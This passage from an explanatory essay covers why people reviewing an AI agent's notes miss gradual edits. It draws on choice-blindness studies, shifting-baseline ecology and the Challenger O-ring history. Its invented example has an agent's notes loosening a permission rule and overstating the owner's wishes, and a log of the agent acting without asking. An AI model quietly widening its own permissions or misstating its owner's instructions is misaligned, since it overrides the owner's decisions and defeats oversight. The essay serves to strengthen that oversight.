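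False reports are also a bigger problem in a longer file. The Glasgow students reported a change in about 18% of the passages that had stayed the same. A reviewer with the same rate of false reports would flag about nine passages in an unaltered file of fifty. She would soon learn to ignore weak suspicions and would then miss more of the real edits. If she can open the earlier version, she can check a suspicion in seconds and has less reason to ignore it.

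But repeated edits give her more chances to notice a change. If she notices each edit with probability *p*, independently of the others, she misses all *n* edits with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 57%, the corrected rate for unemphasized words, she would miss all five edits only about 1.5% of the time. She would miss all five more often than not only if *p* were below about 13%. It could fall that low over a month, but the word-replacement experiments do not show that it does.

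The calculation probably overstates her reliability, because her chances of noticing the edits are not independent. A vague memory of the rule would make her miss several revisions together. Even if she notices each edit, she may then compare the next version with the edited text instead of the original.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people repeatedly read a text that changes a little each time in the same direction. The studies of replaced words and variant editions compare one version with another, and the story experiment looks at a single change within one telling. A direct test could put the permission rule from the invented example into a longer file. One group would read all six versions a week apart, and a second would read only the first and last, five weeks apart. A third group would read an unchanged file six times, to measure how often people report changes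 that didn't happen. If the first group were worse than the second at describing how the rule had changed since the start, the intermediate versions would probably have shifted their baseline. If the first two groups did equally badly, forgetting would be enough to explain their errors.

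## People approving altered statements of their own views

A reader has to remember someone else's passage to catch a replaced word in it. Checking a statement of her own opinions ought to be easier, because she can compare it with what she thinks, even without a copy of the original. Agents' notes contain many statements of their users' opinions, like the line in the earlier example that the user is happy for routine emails to go out. The agent's owner, the person it works for, seems the ideal reviewer for these statements.

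### Editing a paragraph until it fits

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 1,501 UK adults three political propositions each. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A language model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, in versions available in mid-2025) then wrote another paragraph based on the participant's rating, bullet points or finished text. The researchers told participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

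Writers edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they then preferred the model's paragraph, with any edits, to their own. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

Another 10,017 people rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, so it covers text that people might really have sent. When raters saw the AI-assisted text, they judged the same writers to be 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry, on scales from 0 to 100. The largest shift, 23.4 points, was in how informative the paragraph seemed.

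The average shift in political stance was modest, but the changes were much larger for some writers than for others. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unsure, but by fewer than 3 for those who already sounded confident. Part of that gap may be statistical, since a paragraph that got low ratings by chance would tend to score lower than any replacement.

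A writer's own paragraph is also an imperfect record of her opinion, so the model's changes might have brought readers closer to what she thought. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. The distortion was smallest when the model had a full paragraph to rewrite, averaging 4.8 points across 20 scales, compared with 10.5 when it had only a number. Some of the distortion therefore probably came from the model inventing reasons and emphasis.

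### Whether the writers made a mistake

The writers objected to some of these effects in principle. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their political stance seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. They may have approved the paragraphs because they overlooked the exaggeration, or because they thought the better prose made up for it.

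To find out, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up notice before they edited and again before they chose. Some notices warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the risk is an unlikely explanation.

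Another of their experiments also points towards preference. The researchers had the model write several candidates and used software to pick the one whose stance should seem closest to the writer's own. This cut the added extremity by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. The chosen paragraphs sounded less confident and less clear than usual, although writers had wanted both qualities.

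So preference probably explains much of the approval, but writers who saw the notices could still have made mistakes. A writer may believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice exaggeration in the paragraph she is reading. A better test would be to show each writer how readers had rated her two paragraphs and ask whether she still approved. The writers also had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more carefully when their job or reputation depends on the text.

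### A survey with reversed statements

People sometimes accept the opposite of what they said, which a preference for polished prose cannot explain. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news.

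The survey used a magic trick to reverse some of the statements after participants had rated them. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page showed the original statements and covered the reversed versions. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page, leaving the reversed statements beside her unchanged ratings. If she had strongly agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be "forbidden", she now appeared to strongly agree that it should be "permitted".

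The experimenter asked her to turn back, read three of her answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three had been reversed. After each answer, he restated the position she now seemed to hold, to make sure she understood what the rating implied.

Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at the time. Those who noticed usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of the participants, all three agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

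People were more likely to notice a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than others. The people in the park had no reason to expect a change, unlike the readers in the word-replacement experiments.

### Later studies of choice blindness

Psychologists call it choice blindness when people do not notice that they have received something other than what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the first experiment, in which people looked at photographs of two faces and picked the more attractive one, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

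*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar trick played on voters shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. While each participant answered 12 questions on campaign issues, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the participant's own. This changed about seven answers per person. Participants discussed about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of them. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the other political camp.

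Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false total on a 100-millimetre line, compared with about 2 millimetres in a group whose answers were not altered. Hall and colleagues describe 48% of participants as willing to consider switching coalitions, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% moved from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other.

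Later studies found similar effects elsewhere but differed on the consequences. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* tested political statements in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even those they did not challenge. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) did find lasting effects, in two experiments. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to religious attitudes. Several of these studies share authors with the original survey, so the mixed result from Argentina is more informative than another success would have been.

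Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used texts closer to what a reviewer of an agent reads. Fifty paid participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and chose the better one, as people do when companies collect training data for language models. Four times, the next page showed the rejected reply as the participant's choice, with a prompt to justify it. Participants objected to only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose a reply that mentioned Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Since participants had no prior attachment to these texts, the result is better evidence of how well people check a recent judgement than of how well they know their own opinions.

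### Noticing without objecting

All of these figures depend on people speaking up, and some may notice an alteration but keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this with pictures on a computer in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). After the experiment, they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pictures. In the version with colour photographs, people identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and they seldom picked an unaltered pair by mistake. Ten of the 41 participants had never objected, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

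How many swaps people report afterwards varies widely between studies. The table's last column includes both the swaps people reported at once and those they reported later.

| What the experimenters altered | Source | Reported at once | Reported at once or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between faces, by card trick | *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* | 13% | 30% |
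| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | Hall and colleagues | 49% | 50% |
| Choice between colour photographs, on screen | Grassi and colleagues | 56% | 92% |
| Choice between faces, on screen | Grassi and colleagues | 60% | 72% |

The objection is strong for the colour photographs but much weaker for the moral survey. Hall and colleagues asked increasingly direct questions afterwards and finally showed the trick to participants, who seemed surprised. They argue that anyone who noticed would have wanted to say so, to avoid seeming to argue against their own view. Correcting an answer was also easy, since everyone sometimes marks the wrong box.

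The later reports can also be misleading, because someone who remembers liking one photograph and talking about another can work out that a swap occurred even if she missed it at the time. Grassi and colleagues also found that people's pupils widened at swaps they had not reported, which suggests surprise. But with faces, their pupils widened even at swaps they failed to identify later, so a wider pupil may not mean that the person was aware of the change.

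The photograph experiment shows that when people give reasons for an altered choice, this is poor evidence that they missed the alteration. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. Some of the people who defended reversed moral views might have done the same.

Trust in the other person also affects whether people point out a change. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people pointed out more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less competent. An owner whose agent has worked well for months may likewise doubt her own memory before she doubts the notes. If she says nothing, the altered line stays, just as if she had missed it. Wu makes the same point about training data. But an owner who noticed the change may only need an easy way to object, while one who missed it needs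 to see her original words.

### Judging whether a statement is acceptable

A plausible explanation for these results is that people judge whether they could agree with the text, which is easier than the intended task of recalling their earlier view and comparing it with the text. They would then accept a fluent, reasonable statement even if it differs from what they said. This is close to good-enough reading, but here readers fail to retrieve their own opinions.

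*Depolarizing American voters*, which gave people in the United States false feedback about their survey answers, proposes a related explanation, in which people treat the answers they see as evidence about themselves and infer the reasons behind them. A participant who sees "permitted" marked looks for reasons she would have chosen it, and for most political questions she can find some.

In the election study, around half of the people whose voting intentions did not follow the false total mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. They apparently checked the sheet against something outside it. However, people who felt certain about their political views corrected no more answers than people who did not.

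This explanation is an inference, because the experiments did not directly measure whether people tried to recall their earlier view. Some may have recalled it and changed their minds, especially if they had been nearly indifferent. Some participants in Wu's experiment did not object to the swapped reply, yet justified it with reasons that fitted the one they had actually chosen. They seem to have remembered something about their choice without using it to check the page, as viewers of a changing picture may also do.

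### When an owner reads what she supposedly wants

Suppose an owner tells her agent that it may confirm meeting times with one client without asking her. Weeks later, she reads in its notes that she is happy for routine emails to go out. If she asks herself whether that sounds reasonable, she may well decide it does. To catch the error, she has to remember that she gave permission for only one client and one kind of email.

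Recording her exact words and the date next to each preference the agent attributes to her would help. She could then check where the line came from as well as whether it sounds plausible. Writing down her wishes before she opens the file might help too, but she would have to compare her list with the notes line by line. The writers in the 2026 study had just set out their opinions and still approved paragraphs that misrepresented them. A general warning to be careful probably won't do much. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, experimenters altered people's choices when identifying someone, and warnings led people to notice sooner but not more often.

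Approving a wrong line may also change what the owner wants. If she agrees that she is happy for routine emails to go out, and thinks of reasons why, she may come to believe it. The line would then match her current view, so checking it with her later would not reveal the mistake. The evidence that altered answers change attitudes is mixed, but the possibility is a reason to keep her original instruction rather than rely on asking her again.

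A colleague reviewing the notes for the owner would have even less to check them against, because she does not know what the owner asked for. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people which posts a model had altered, and the participants were right 49% of the time. Participants also rated posts as more trustworthy when the model had followed a detailed prompt that told it, among other things, to add an idea missing from the original. A colleague could similarly find an invented preference convincing.

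All of these experiments changed the text in a single step, so they are evidence that people check text poorly in general, but they cannot show that gradual change is harder to catch. If people miss about half of all complete reversals, an agent's account of its owner could become badly inaccurate without any gradual drift. It is also unclear whether people would have missed smaller changes more often. In the moral survey, people with more extreme ratings noticed more reversals, but the reversals also moved their answers further along the scale, so either the size of the change or the strength of their views could explain the difference. In the election study, the answers people corrected had moved no further than the ones they accepted.

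## Fish stocks, garden birds and weather: how the remembered normal moves

Ecologists have found that as an environment changes over decades, people's idea of what is normal can change with it. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this in a short essay and called it the "shifting baseline syndrome". As Soga and Gaston summarize his argument in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as the unspoiled state and judge later changes against it. Their successors start with fewer fish and treat those smaller stocks as unspoiled.

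If a fish stock halves during each of three scientists' successive careers, each scientist sees a fall of 50%, but the stock loses 87.5% of its fish overall. All three may count the fish accurately every year and report the decline honestly. More careful counting would not correct the error, because each scientist measures the decline from the start of their own career.

Real fisheries show a similar pattern. In the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources have declined by at least 60% over 50 years, younger fishers named only about a quarter as many depleted sites and species as older fishers. At Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of older beach-seine fishers recognized one shark species as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*.

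### Never having known and having forgotten

A baseline can shift in two ways. In generational amnesia, newcomers never knew the earlier state, and nobody tells them about it. In personal amnesia, people who knew the earlier state forget it and come to believe that things were always much as they are now.

Researchers cannot establish either from interviews alone. A retired fisher who says the bay used to be full of cod may be right, or she may be remembering her youth too fondly. In 2009 Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, which researchers have widely adopted. Measurements must show that the environment changed, and researchers must compare people's beliefs about the past with those measurements. If older people's accounts fit the record better than younger people's, the likely cause is generational amnesia. If people lived through a measured change but believe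 nothing changed, personal amnesia is a possible explanation, although they may never have noticed the change. People who remember a change that the measurements do not show have a memory illusion.

Papworth and colleagues studied a village in Yorkshire, where younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over 20 years. They also studied hunting communities in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea.

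### Garden birds and nature reserves

Birds suit this test well because volunteers in Britain have counted them for decades. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people online about long-term changes in ten British bird species and compared the answers with national survey data. The researchers compared each person's rankings of the species with the biological data for the present and for the year that person turned 18 (Jones, 2021, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*).

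Older participants' beliefs agreed better with the data, as expected from generational amnesia. Older people were also more likely to see a need for conservation action, though only for three declining species. This second result connects what people believe about the past with what they want done now, whereas most studies of shifting baselines measure only the beliefs.

The same research group then interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds on English reserves, and asked about six species. The researchers paired people with more and less experience and compared their estimates of how many birds a reserve had now, how many it had held at its peak and how many it should aim for. Experience made no significant difference to any of these estimates. A study with so few people could easily miss a real effect, but the researchers calculated that any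 effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice. Jones concludes that shifting baselines may be a smaller threat to conservation management than people had assumed.

One plausible reason is that these people use counts. A newcomer to a reserve who can look up how many lapwings nested there in 1990 does not need to have seen them. That would be encouraging for reviewers of agents' notes, who can also have records. But the comparison would only reveal newcomers who knew less than their experienced colleagues. It would miss experienced colleagues who had forgotten the past and now had the same lowered baseline as everyone else.

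### How strong the evidence is

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies from 30 countries, containing 77 measures of how people of different ages or levels of experience perceive the environment. They sorted each measure by whether older or younger people perceived more decline or held a higher baseline, meaning that they thought of a richer or healthier environment as normal.

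| Subject | Measures | Older people's baseline higher | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people's baseline higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Of the 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 (86%) were in the direction Pauly would have predicted. If the measures with no clear direction count as failures, the share falls to 71%. Either way, the pattern is too consistent to be chance. It appears in rich and poor countries and in most parts of the world.

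The count gives tiny and huge differences the same weight, whether or not they were statistically significant. The studies averaged 2.0 out of 5 on a standard quality scale. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that fisheries researchers may also have left studies unpublished when they found no effect of age. This could explain part of the near-perfect score for fish.

More seriously, most of the studies had no detailed measurements of the past, so they cannot pass the test Papworth and colleagues proposed. Soga and Gaston think memory illusions are unlikely to explain much, since nearly all the places studied really had deteriorated. But many of the studies asked how much the environment had changed, and a fisher of 70 has lived through more change than a fisher of 25. Both may describe their own years at sea correctly. The younger one's ignorance of earlier decades does not show that she overlooked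 anything, though it is still a problem for anyone who relies on her idea of normal.

None of the studies followed the same people over time either, so they are much better evidence of generational amnesia than of personal amnesia. To show personal amnesia, researchers would have to record what a person believed and ask her again years later.

Newer results are mixed. In a survey of 899 German speakers, younger participants were generally less likely to recognize changes in biodiversity, but the pattern did not hold for every age group. Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, interviewed people in two communities in northeastern Brazil, one near a degraded forest and one near a protected forest. About 210 of them said whether each of ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become more common, less common or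 neither since their childhood or first contact with it. The researchers expected older people near the degraded forest to report the most change, but perceptions were fairly similar across age groups in both communities.

That is weaker evidence against shifting baselines than it looks, because the answers had only three options. Someone who had seen a tree almost vanish over 60 years and someone who had seen it thin out over ten would both have said "less common". da Silva and colleagues also asked people which medicinal uses of the plants they had learned from or taught to others, and they suggest that elders who pass on what they know can protect younger people from a shifted baseline. A reviewer could do the same for a successor by explaining how a rule used to be worded.

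### When unusual weather stops being worth a comment

Baselines can shift in far less than a generation. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed or cooled more than others since then, so they could test whether people reacted differently to the same weather in places that had already had several unusual years.

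People wrote more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. In the coldest quarter of the data, temperatures below the 1980s average no longer drew extra comment once a county had experienced them for more than five years in a row. The effect of hot, humid weather seemed to fade even faster, though the estimates are less precise. From the pattern of decline, the researchers inferred that people were apparently using the weather of two to eight years earlier as their baseline, with the years from two to four counting most.

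A little algebra shows what a baseline like this does to a steady trend. Write *T* for this year's temperature and *B* for the remembered normal, a weighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years ago:

*B* = *w*₂*T*₋₂ + *w*₃*T*₋₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₋₈

Here *T*₋₂ is the temperature two years ago, and the weights add up to one. If the temperature rises by *r* degrees every year, *T*₋₂ is 2*r* below today's value, *T*₋₃ is 3*r* below it, and so on. The gap between today's temperature and the remembered normal is therefore *r* × *L*, where *L* is the average age of the memories, calculated with the same weights. This gap does not depend on how many years ago the trend began.

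If the climate warms by 0.05 °C a year and *L* is four years, today feels 0.2 °C warmer than normal after ten years of warming, and still only 0.2 °C warmer after fifty, when the total rise is 2.5 °C. Moore and colleagues did a more realistic version of this calculation with 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future. The United States became much hotter over the century relative to 1981–2010, but relative to the moving baseline the average year was only slightly warm, and 26% of years would have seemed cool.

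The researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather, to check whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted and the weather no longer bothered them. These posts were gloomier in unusually cold weather and in unusually hot, humid weather, even after five to ten years of exposure. People did not seem to mind the conditions any less, although they had long since stopped remarking on the temperature.

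But people may stop commenting on the weather without forgetting what it used to be like. A resident might remember the milder winters of her childhood and have nothing new to say about the fifth cold one. She would then have accepted the change knowingly, as the engineers in the space shuttle program did with recorded damage. The data also cover less than three years, so the researchers inferred people's memories from each county's weather history, even for newcomers who had spent the earlier years elsewhere. The study concerns ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues note that storms, floods and wildfires may be much harder to get used to.

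### The same trend as a two-state record

If people judge a slow trend against the recent past, it might help to show them the whole trend at once, though how it is displayed makes a difference. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about Townsville, an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half of them saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

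On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake record rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which psychologists would call small to moderate. Oddly, people who saw only the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3) than people who saw the temperatures themselves (6.6).

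The effect held up in a replication with 440 people. It also held up when the temperature graph included a trend line, so it wasn't simply due to people missing the upward trend. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.76 and 6.71, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025).

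Liu and colleagues think the lake record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In another experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake record said it had a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither had such a point, because the researchers had made both change at a constant rate. People who believed they had seen a shift also gave higher ratings for climate change.

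The researchers then built a statistical model that calculates the probability that the data changed abruptly in each year of a series. The model produced sharper peaks for lake records than for temperatures, as people had. Temperatures vary from year to year, and the model can treat a small drift as part of that scatter. A lake record has no separate measure of scatter, so if freezes are common early on and rare later, the model's simplest explanation is that the chance of freezing dropped. When the researchers set the model to assume much less scatter in the temperatures, it found sharper changes there too.

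Part of the effect may be emotional, since people can't skate on a lake that no longer freezes. The researchers tested this by relabelling the same two-state record as "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". These duller labels lowered the ratings when the trend was unclear but made little difference when it was clear.

Nobody can say what the right score for Townsville would be, so a higher rating is not necessarily more accurate. Participants also saw 80 years of data in about two minutes, whereas people who live through a change get the data piece by piece. Liu and colleagues accept this, and they don't know whether a two-state record would keep people from getting used to a change as they live through it.

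For an agent, the closest equivalent of the lake is a log that records whether the agent asked first each time it acted outside its workspace. A page on which "asked" gives way to "did not ask" over six months might alarm an owner more than a graph of a slowly rising drift score. She would still be investigating the problem if she concluded that something had suddenly gone wrong in March, though she could waste time looking for an event that never happened.

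A reviewer can apply the same idea to the wording of a rule by answering a fixed question about each version. In the invented example at the start, she might ask whether the agent must check with the user when it cannot tell what the user would think. The answer is yes for the original and the first three revisions and no for the last two, and this jump reflects a real change in the rule. But the first three revisions also loosened the rule without changing the answer, so one question is not enough. Someone also has to write the questions before the drift begins, or the baseline may have moved by the time the reviewer chooses them.

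### New and long-serving reviewers

A person who takes over the review of an agent's notes is in much the same position as the beginners at Arraial do Cabo. If she starts at revision 3 of the permission rule, which lets the agent act if the user would probably approve, she has no reason to think the rule was ever different. Like the fishers who thought the shark was naturally rare, she can supply a sensible explanation for the current rule. She might catch every later edit and still know nothing of the first three. Reviewers can also be replaced in an afternoon, much faster than the decades it takes for one generation of fishers to replace another.

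A long-serving reviewer has read the original rule, but she has read every later version more recently. If her memory works at all like the weather baseline, she may remember revision 2 or 3 as the original, and each month's file will seem only slightly different from it, however long the drift has lasted. Nobody appears to have tested this with text. If this is right, she may be harder to help than the newcomer, who knows she missed the beginning and so has a reason to look up the original.

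In an earlier review, Soga and Gaston called the lack of historical data arguably the fundamental cause of shifting baselines. Saving an exact copy of a text's first version removes that cause, because neither reviewer then has to rely on memory.

Saving a baseline early matters. Most schemes that monitor biodiversity in Europe began late in the 20th century, when human pressure had already passed half its present level, so their oldest records describe an environment that had already changed a great deal. An owner who starts keeping copies of her agent's files after four months has the same problem, because her oldest copy looks like the original but already includes four months of changes.

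People also have to use the record. According to historical records, people were already exploiting the Dogger Bank, a large shallow area of the North Sea, before the 16th century, and fish there have declined over long periods. Planners nevertheless set its conservation targets from present-day data alone. Soga and Gaston also point out that nature has no single correct baseline, and this is partly true of files too. If the owner deliberately relaxed a rule in the second month, the wording she approved then is a better standard for that rule than the first draft.

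Even a reviewer who finds the original may not want to restore it. In north-central Arizona, a century of fire suppression has made the pine forests much denser. Rural residents, who live closest to the trees, were less willing than others to support thinning them, and the researchers who surveyed them suspected that a thinned forest no longer looked healthy to people used to a dense one. An owner whose agent has spent half a year handling her email without asking might feel the same about an old rule that made it ask every time. She would find it easier to judge that rule fairly if she had written down what it was meant to prevent when she adopted it.

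## The space shuttle: damage that was recorded and then accepted

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers had known for more than four years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints. Unlike young fishers who never saw the sea in its earlier state, the engineers had measurements from nearly every flight and a design that allowed no damage. They recorded and discussed the damage, and agreed to keep flying.

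### What the design allowed

The company Morton Thiokol built each booster for NASA from steel segments. Workers connected the segments at the launch site, in what engineers called field joints. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The pressure at ignition was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. If that ring failed to seal, the secondary ring would take over. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them.

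Tests cast doubt on this design well before the first flight. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the metal parts of the joint to press together, but the parts bent away from each other and loosened their hold on the rings. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two memos that the head of the motor branch signed, and the second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo.

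NASA at first classified the joint as "1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the secondary ring. In December 1982 Marshall removed the R because tests had shown that the secondary ring might stop sealing as the pressure rose. NASA's rules required a backup for parts of this kind, so in March 1983 officials approved a waiver. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, but the official list included no such exception.

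### Four years of damaged seals

The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and engineers found the first burned ring after the second flight. The table gives the main cases from the Presidential Commission. Some of the damage was in the joint between the booster and its nozzle, which also had two rings.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why NASA flew again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inch (1.3 mm) burned from a primary ring in a field joint | The review before the next flight did not discuss it |
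| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint | By calculation, no more than 0.090 inch could burn away, and a ring missing 0.095 inch had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Hot gas had passed the primary ring in four joints, and heat had affected a secondary ring | The rings' exposure to gas was brief, and each joint had a second ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and its secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch | The leak test before launch had been too weak to reveal a faulty ring |

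The reasoning in 1984 left little room for error, since 0.095 inch is only about 5% more than 0.090. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, nevertheless told the Commission that the margin was wide. He compared the worst damage anyone had seen in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with a later test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. His margin was that wide only if future damage would be no worse than past damage, whereas the 1984 reasoning had allowed for the worst damage the engineers thought possible.

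After the damage of January 1985, engineers prepared an 18-page analysis that listed low temperature as a likely contributor. By the time the matter reached NASA's most senior review, the analysis had shrunk to one chart that omitted temperature. The chart cited the 1984 review as its authority and listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and the backup ring, although Marshall had officially stopped relying on that ring more than two years earlier.

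The damage from April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers resolved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for every later flight, six times in a row, because engineers had explained the damage. Before each launch, workers pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks, and at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hold the air in even if the primary ring was faulty. At 200, the air would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring.

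The air also left holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through the holes and burned the rings. Engineers at both organizations knew this. Nozzle joints had been damaged on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. NASA and Thiokol accepted the higher pressure anyway, because they wanted to be sure the rings could seal.

### How one decision became the precedent for the next

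In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argues that the people who made these decisions mostly followed NASA's rules. When they found damage, they analysed it, looked for a cause, estimated how bad it could get and argued at a formal review that the shuttle could still fly. Each decision to accept damage made sense given the previous one. In laboratory studies of gradual cheating, by contrast, people know that they are breaking a rule.

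Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that a launch constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". Every flight that came back with damage enlarged that base, so the limit of what counted as familiar could rise but would not come back down after a good flight. When a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flying had gone up along with the damage, Mulloy agreed.

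Even the engineers who opposed the last launch reasoned from precedent. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol, who had warned about the joints for months, told the Presidential Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had". On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C). They took this limit from the joint temperature on the January 1985 flight, which was both the coldest and the worst so far, with hot gas getting past four rings.

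The safe returns seemed to support each decision. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is little evidence that the next will be safe. Challenger's last launch was the program's 25th, after 24 safe ones. If one launch in twenty ended in disaster on average, 24 safe launches in a row would still happen about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). An agent that misjudges one email in twenty would get through 30 emails without a mistake about a fifth of the time. Both calculations assume that conditions stay the same, but they had changed on the morning of Challenger's launch, when the joint was at about 31 °F.

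### The flights without damage

On the night before the launch, managers and engineers discussed by telephone whether the cold would stop the rings from sealing. They looked at the temperatures of the earlier flights with damaged rings. Those ranged from 53 to 75 °F and showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission later added the flights without ring damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 °F or above.

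These counts match the Commission's own flight-by-flight record only for field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger. Nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather too, and including them raises the number of warmer flights with damage to ten out of twenty. The pattern in the field joints is still unlikely to be luck. If temperature made no difference, and leaving out one flight whose boosters sank, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damaged field joints is about 1 in 250.

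The stronger leak test could also explain some of the difference, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds. But NASA also used that pressure before 11 warmer flights, and only two of them had damaged field joints. The Commission called damage almost certain below 65 °F, a strong conclusion to draw from four flights.

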